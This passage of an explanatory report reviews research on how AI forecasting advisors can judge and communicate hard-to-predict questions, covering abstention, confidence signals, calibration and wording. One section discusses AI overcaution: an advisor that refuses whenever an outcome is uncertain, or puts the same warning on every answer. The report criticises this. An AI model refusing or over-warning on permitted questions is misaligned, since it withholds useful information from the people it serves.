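Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 artificial examples, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model never answered any of the original 40 share-price questions, however much data it was given, though with only 40 cases its true rate of answering could still be as high as 9%. It still answered questions that the data settled.

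A model could seem to recognise unanswerable questions by simply refusing every question about the future. Aggarwal tested for this with two kinds of question. Some were about the future but answerable, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, which anyone who knows the time can work out. Others were about the present but had hidden answers, such as the result of a die that someone had rolled and covered. The trained model answered 96% of the first kind and declined all of the second, so it had learned more than to refuse questions about the future.

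The training failed under some prompts. When the required answer format left no room for reasoning, the trained models' accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. Many of the models also responded to unpredictable questions by requesting a search that could not help. One model, trained on a slightly smaller set of 516 examples, answered all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and rain questions, giving probabilities that were on average 18.5 points from 50%.

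The training also made the models' stated confidence less reliable. When they had to answer without reasoning first, the models trained on all 540 examples stated an average confidence of 84% on answerable questions but were right 57% of the time. The only probabilities in their training examples were 10% and 90%.

### Stated confidence, agreement and past results

If a model's decision to answer is unreliable, an AI advisor needs another way to judge when to trust the model. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compares several signals on questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The table shows how often each signal gave a higher rank to a case where a language model beat the existing forecast than to a case where it didn't. Guessing would score 50%.

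| Signal | Used directly | After fitting to past results |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (four models) | 46–50% | 53–57% |
| Model disagreement | 59% | 61% |
| The model's estimate of its chance of beating the existing forecast | 59% | 61% |
| Scored record, combined with other signals | – | 68% |

Stated confidence was no help when used directly. The scored record did best, but at 68% it still made many mistakes, and part of its advantage comes from combining several signals. The test also measures only whether a model will beat another forecast, which can happen even when a question is almost impossible for both forecasters.

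Agreement between models can be misleading, even though it seems more objective than confidence. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) examined 928 forecasts of three-month returns on shares and other assets. Each was the average of forecasts from seven AI "advisors", all versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions. The average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the advisors agreed most, and by 21.1 points in the quarter where they agreed least.

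The advisors agreed about assets whose prices moved little. A forecast of no change missed by 9.9 points for those assets, compared with 21.2 points for the assets on which they agreed less. The advisors did no better than that forecast on the assets they agreed about, so their agreement was not a sign of skill.

Agreement about direction didn't help either. When at least six of the seven advisors expected the same direction, they were right 53% of the time. When fewer agreed, the majority was right 54% of the time. Ramdowar founded the company that sells these forecasts, but the results are unfavourable to it.

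Agreement can still help identify hard questions, even if it doesn't show skill. Selecting assets with steady past prices was simpler and worked better in Ramdowar's data. Forecasts for the steadiest 25% of assets had an average error of only 8.0 points, but that advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four periods, so it may not last. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that disagreement between language models rating the same company disclosures had no significant link with analysts' later forecast errors.

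### When a weaker model improves a forecast

A scored record can also show how much weight to give a model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster may add more to a combination than a stronger one if it makes different mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues call a model's value alongside an existing forecast its "relative competence", and they estimate it from questions whose outcomes are known. In its simplest form, their method is

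new forecast = existing forecast + weight × (model's forecast − existing forecast).

If a market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70%, a model puts it at 55%, and the model's weight is 0.2, the combined forecast is 0.70 + 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.70) = 0.67, or 67%.

The right weight for the model's forecast depends on whether moving towards it tends to correct the market's errors. Suppose the market's forecast is 70% and the model's is 55%, and in past cases with these two forecasts the event happened 67% of the time. The market was 3 points too high and the model 12 points too low. The model was much less accurate, but moving one-fifth of the way from the market's forecast to the model's would have corrected the market's error. If the event had happened 70% of the time, the best weight for the model would have been zero.

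Tiwari and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, with separate weights for different sources, on 4,974 questions. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, even after the researchers corrected those forecasts for past errors. Adding the models to the existing forecasts still improved the score by 3.4%. The models' average weight was 0.20 when combined with the markets and crowds that had the fewest participants, and 0.03 with those that had the most. In the interest-rate example, a weight of 0.03 would barely change the market's 70%.

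The models helped more when they forecast without seeing the existing forecast. Seeing it made their own forecasts more accurate but roughly halved what they could add to it, probably because they partly copied it. An advisor that wants a second opinion should therefore get the model's forecast before showing the model the market price.

The gain was close to zero on Polymarket, weather and Yahoo Finance questions, but for different reasons. Polymarket's prices already had a Brier score of 0.060, perhaps helped by questions with obvious answers, so the models had little to correct. On the 95 financial questions, the existing forecasts scored 0.242, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and the models couldn't improve on them. An advisor should therefore consider abstaining on the financial questions, but it can report the market price on Polymarket questions.

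These results come from older models that forecast past events without search tools. On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside, the gain was similar in size, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

### A spread around a probability

An advisor might also want to show how firmly a probability is established. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. A small language model takes the question and another model's forecast, then returns a range of possible probabilities with a weight on each. The weighted average is the new forecast, and the spread shows how uncertain the probability is.

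The range comes from a beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, *α* and *β*. Its average is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), and its spread shrinks as the parameters grow. Parameters of 30 and 20 give the same 60% average as parameters of 3 and 2, but the typical deviation is about 7 percentage points for the first pair and 20 for the second.

A yes-or-no outcome can't show which of these curves is better, because both give the event a 60% chance. Single outcomes can also mislead a model during training. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The correct chance of a six is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, training gives the highest reward to a forecast of 100%. Levy trained models on prediction-market prices instead of outcomes. Dai and colleagues used both outcomes and human forecasts. They set the width of the curve by how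 much Metaculus forecasters disagreed or how much Polymarket prices moved.

On 1,614 later questions, the calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, while the human forecasts scored 0.061. The calibrator's spread also tracked the size of errors better than the model's stated confidence did. Variation between repeated runs of the model was more useful than stated confidence, but it distinguished poorly between the most uncertain cases.

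The link between spread and error is partly mathematical. For a given *α* + *β*, the spread is widest when the average is 50%, which is also where even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has the worst expected Brier score. Dai and colleagues excluded sports, weather and cryptocurrency because they considered them hard to model, so the test left out many of the questions on which an advisor most needs to abstain.

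A wide spread means that people are unsure of the probability, which is different from being unable to predict the outcome. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, but the correct spread is very narrow and centred on 50%.

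## How should an AI advisor say that a question is hard to predict?

An AI advisor might give a 50% chance because the question is about a fair coin, or because the advisor found no useful evidence. A user who sees only "50%" can't tell which. Forecasters disagree about whether the advisor should say which reason applies or just give the number.

### Is a probability enough?

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay on forecasting one-off events, argues for giving a probability without also stating how much knowledge supports it. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin suspected of bias in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails". People know very different amounts about these three cases, but 50% only describes the balance between the outcomes. Similarly, in ordinary speech, a philosopher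 who has studied religion for a lifetime and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds may both say they are not sure whether God exists, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into the answer can ask.

For a single bet that someone has to make now, the essay is right, because the odds are the same in all three cases. The difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose two forecasters begin by treating every possible rate of "yes" as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each then estimates the chance of a yes as

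(past yeses + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2).

Suppose one forecaster has seen 100 cases, 50 of them yes, and another has seen none. Both say 50%. If the next case is a yes, the experienced forecaster moves to 50.5% (52 ÷ 103) and the other to 67% (2 ÷ 3).

This matters to anyone who can wait before deciding. Suppose a bet gains $100 on a yes and loses $100 on a no, and the bettor may watch one case first. At 50%, betting immediately is worth nothing on average. With no past cases, the bettor has an even chance of seeing a yes, which raises the value of the bet to about $33. After a no, the bettor can decline. The option to wait is therefore worth about $17. If the 50% estimate is based on 100 past cases, the option is worth about 49 cents.

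The essay's author accepts that some probabilities are more "lightly held" than others, so the remaining dispute is mostly about who should raise the subject. Two experts can easily ask each other how firmly they hold a probability, but many users of an AI advisor won't know to ask. The advisor can tell them in one extra sentence.

That sentence should tell the user whether the doubt comes from ignorance, which more research could reduce, or from chance, which it couldn't.

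### What "confidence" can mean

In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that this could have meant a 90% chance, or a 60% chance on which most analysts agreed. They divide confidence into three parts:

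- the reliability of the evidence, meaning how far the estimate rests on facts about this case instead of the analyst's prior beliefs
- the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how far informed people could disagree about the probability
- responsiveness to new information, meaning how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further work in the time available.

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, was almost sure that a reactor in Syria belonged to a weapons programme, but could find no other parts of it. He reported low confidence, and President Bush decided not to attack. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so there was time to learn more. In 2011 President Obama's advisers were less certain that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One put the chance at 95% and another at 60%. But they had run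 out of practical ways to find out, and the occupants might leave, so Obama ordered a raid.

For some questions, the evidence is poor and opinions differ widely, but the estimate is unlikely to change. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of whether another global financial crisis will occur within ten years. If an AI advisor says only that it has "low confidence", the user may wait for better information that never comes.

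Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security officials three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. Each description gave a probability and a short statement about each part of confidence. All three parts affected the officials' answers. Telling them that further work could change the estimate had twice the effect on their willingness to wait as on any other answer.

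In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated the three parts on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns across questions. These people had no special training, so many users of an AI advisor could probably understand the distinction too. The experiments don't show that making the distinction leads to better decisions, because the imaginary cases had no outcomes.

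### How professional forecasters express doubt

Weather services give different kinds of forecast depending on how far ahead they are looking. For tomorrow, they give a temperature for each hour. For next week, they rely more on ranges and chances of rain, and for next season they give only the odds of unusually warm or wet weather. The US Climate Prediction Center divides past seasons into three equally common groups: below normal, near normal and above normal. Where it has no reason to favour any group, it labels the area "equal chances" on its map. Readers can then see that the forecast is a base rate and that the forecasters have nothing better.

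After a large earthquake, the USGS publishes the odds of further earthquakes of various sizes over the next day, week, month and year. Central banks have often used fan charts, in which coloured bands around a forecast widen as it looks further ahead. The Bank of England introduced one for inflation in 1996. In 2024, Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended dropping fan charts, partly because the public paid them little attention.

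Intelligence analysts and climate scientists often express uncertainty in words that have official definitions. US analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale.

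| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on one scale and "about as likely as not" on the other. Readers also bring their own definitions, and tend to take the IPCC's "very likely" to mean 65 to 75%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes an adviser who gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" and later explained that this meant 25%. President Kennedy had thought the phrase meant better odds. An AI advisor can avoid this problem by giving the percentage.

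Both organisations treat confidence separately from likelihood. The IPCC bases confidence on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Under ICD 203, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. Analysts must also explain the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, list developments that would change it. But the directive does not define the confidence levels. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have therefore used them inconsistently. An AI advisor that labelled its forecasts "low confidence" without defining the term would have the same problem.

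### Does admitting doubt reduce trust?

Developers may worry that users will stop trusting an advisor that admits doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust. In one, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. All the participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

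| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no clear effect on trust in the source. The sentence reduced trust in the number more than three times as much as the range did. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding a range made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021), describes a growing body of research with similar results.

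It is reasonable for people to trust a number somewhat less once they learn that it is uncertain. It is more worrying that readers paid so little attention to how uncertain the number was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people rated the figure as about equally uncertain. They had nothing to compare the range with. An advisor could supply a comparison, for example by telling the user that its range for next year's growth is almost as wide as the range of growth in past years.

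Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, so a single cautious word is probably too weak a warning. The experiments used human institutions' figures about the present, and people may react differently to an AI system's forecast.

### Can language models put uncertainty into words?

Language models are much better at describing how likely an event is than how uncertain the estimate is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 estimates of an event's probability, such as the chance of a flood. The lists varied in whether the estimates clustered around a low or high probability, and in how tightly they clustered. For each list, the models chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood and one of seven for the uncertainty. A model scored close to 1 if it used the whole scale and its phrases rose and fell with the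 numbers.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly used phrases such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", no matter how tightly the estimates clustered. Giving them summary figures for each list did not help, so the difficulty was probably in choosing the words rather than in the arithmetic.

The test may make the models look worse than they are. Even in the most scattered lists, the estimates typically differed from their average by only about 7 percentage points, so a model answering sensibly might never choose "completely uncertain", but the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

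Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, at least on factual questions. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give an answer and then a probability *p* that the answer was right. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. This equals one point for being right, minus the squared error in *p* (the Brier score), so it rewards both right answers and accurate confidence. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 38 percentage points to 5, while accuracy stayed at about 35%.

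An AI forecaster must also judge whether anyone could know the answer in advance, but models don't reliably do this unless a user asks. A developer could use fixed labels based on past scores instead of relying on the model's choice of words.

### Four ways to answer

An advisor that refuses to forecast avoids presenting a guess as knowledge, but it may also withhold useful information. In the region with one large earthquake a century, the chance of one in the next 30 years is about 26%, so a $500 repair that would prevent $10,000 of damage in an earthquake prevents an average of $2,600 in damage over that time. A homeowner who hears only that nobody can predict earthquakes won't learn this, and may turn to a source that makes up a date. An advisor that refused whenever the outcome was uncertain also couldn't forecast tomorrow's rain. Refusal makes more sense when there are no comparable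 past cases, or when the forecast itself could do serious damage, as with a prediction that a particular bank will fail.

Giving the base rate is a better default when nobody has beaten it. But the figure depends on which past cases the advisor chooses. GDP fell in 12% of the calendar years in the 63-country study of recession forecasts, whereas 12 US recessions began in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, which is 15% a year. A base rate can also go out of date suddenly, for example after a large earthquake nearby. Unless the advisor explains where the number came from, the user may think it reflects current conditions.

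A range works well for quantities such as sales or economic growth. With a typical error of 1.8 points, a forecast of 1.8% growth becomes a range from −1.2% to 4.8%, which should contain the outcome about 90% of the time. This range shows a business that it should be ready for a recession. The main danger is that the range has the wrong width. Language models often make this mistake when they choose the width themselves, so the advisor should base it on past forecast errors. For a yes-or-no question, a range such as "10 to 40%" shows doubt about the probability but not whether anyone can predict the outcome.

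The remaining option is to give a number with a label for how predictable the question is. The label could depend on the best skill forecasters have shown at the same horizon, measured against the base rate or another simple baseline. For example, "low" could mean a skill below 5%, "moderate" 5 to 30%, and "high" above 30%. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts would then get "moderate" at one year, where their skill is about 17%, and "low" at two years, where it is about zero. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but users could look them up and researchers could check them. A question without a scored record should be labelled "untested" rather than "low", because nobody has shown that it is unpredictable.

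A warning that a question is hard to predict can fail if it appears too often. Suppose 20 out of 100 questions are very hard to predict, but the advisor puts the same warning on all 100 answers. Users can't use the warning to find the 20, and they will probably learn to skip it. The warning is useful only if the advisor leaves it off the kinds of forecasts that have a good record, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

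For most questions, a number with a label is the best of these options, because users learn both the odds and how much to expect from the forecast. When predictability is low, the number should usually be close to the base rate.

### What a good answer contains

The label needs some explanation, which an advisor can give in a few sentences covering five points.

1. The base rate, and which past cases it comes from.
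2. Any adjustment, and the reason for it. If there is no good reason to adjust, the advisor should say so.
3. The scored record at this horizon. If there isn't one, the advisor can use the checks for judging a question in advance, such as whether anyone can observe the forces that will decide the outcome.
4. What would change the estimate, and whether the user could learn it before having to decide.
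5. A plan that works either way. If nobody can predict the outcome, a user often gains more from limiting the damage of a wrong guess than from a slightly better probability.

Showing the steps also lets users disagree with one of them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of a forecast's value can come from the process of making it, and that people lose this value when they get only a number from a machine. A shop owner who sees the base rate and the adjustment can ask whether the adjustment makes sense for their own town.

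### Two sample answers

The following answers are illustrations, not the output of an AI system. In the first, a shop owner asks in December 2026 whether a US recession will start in the next 12 months, because they are thinking of opening a second shop.

> The chance of a recession is about 20%, and its predictability is low. Since 1946, US recessions have started at a rate of about 15% a year. Economists surveyed in July put the chance at 25%. This estimate moves only halfway from the long-run rate to theirs because economists have a poor record this far ahead. In a study of 63 countries, they had forecast only 5 of 153 recessions by April of the year before. More research today probably wouldn't change the estimate much. A clear rise in unemployment would, but a recession might already have begun by then. If you open the shop, a lease you can end early and hiring in stages would limit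 your losses in a recession, though they may cost you a little if the economy keeps growing.

The halfway adjustment is a judgement, and another advisor could reasonably say 15% or 25%. Because the answer explains the adjustment, the user can see why the estimates differ.

In the second example, someone asks whether a large earthquake will strike their region this year. The region, which is imaginary, has had one about every 100 years.

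> The chance of a major earthquake here this year is about 1%, and the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is about 26%. The 1% is the long-run rate, and there is no good reason to change it, because the region has had no large earthquake recently. Predictability is low. Nobody has ever predicted the date of a major earthquake, and more research today wouldn't help. A strong earthquake nearby would raise the odds for a while, and the official aftershock forecast would then be a better guide than this estimate. Fixing tall furniture and your water heater to the wall and storing some drinking water are worthwhile whether the earthquake comes this year or in 50 years. The risk this year is too small to be a reason to move away.

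The "low" label doesn't contradict the 99% chance of a year without a large earthquake, because that figure only reflects how rare large earthquakes are.

Someone who asks a quick question may not want two paragraphs. The advisor could give a shorter answer, such as "About 1%, which is the long-run rate; nobody can currently do better", and offer the rest.
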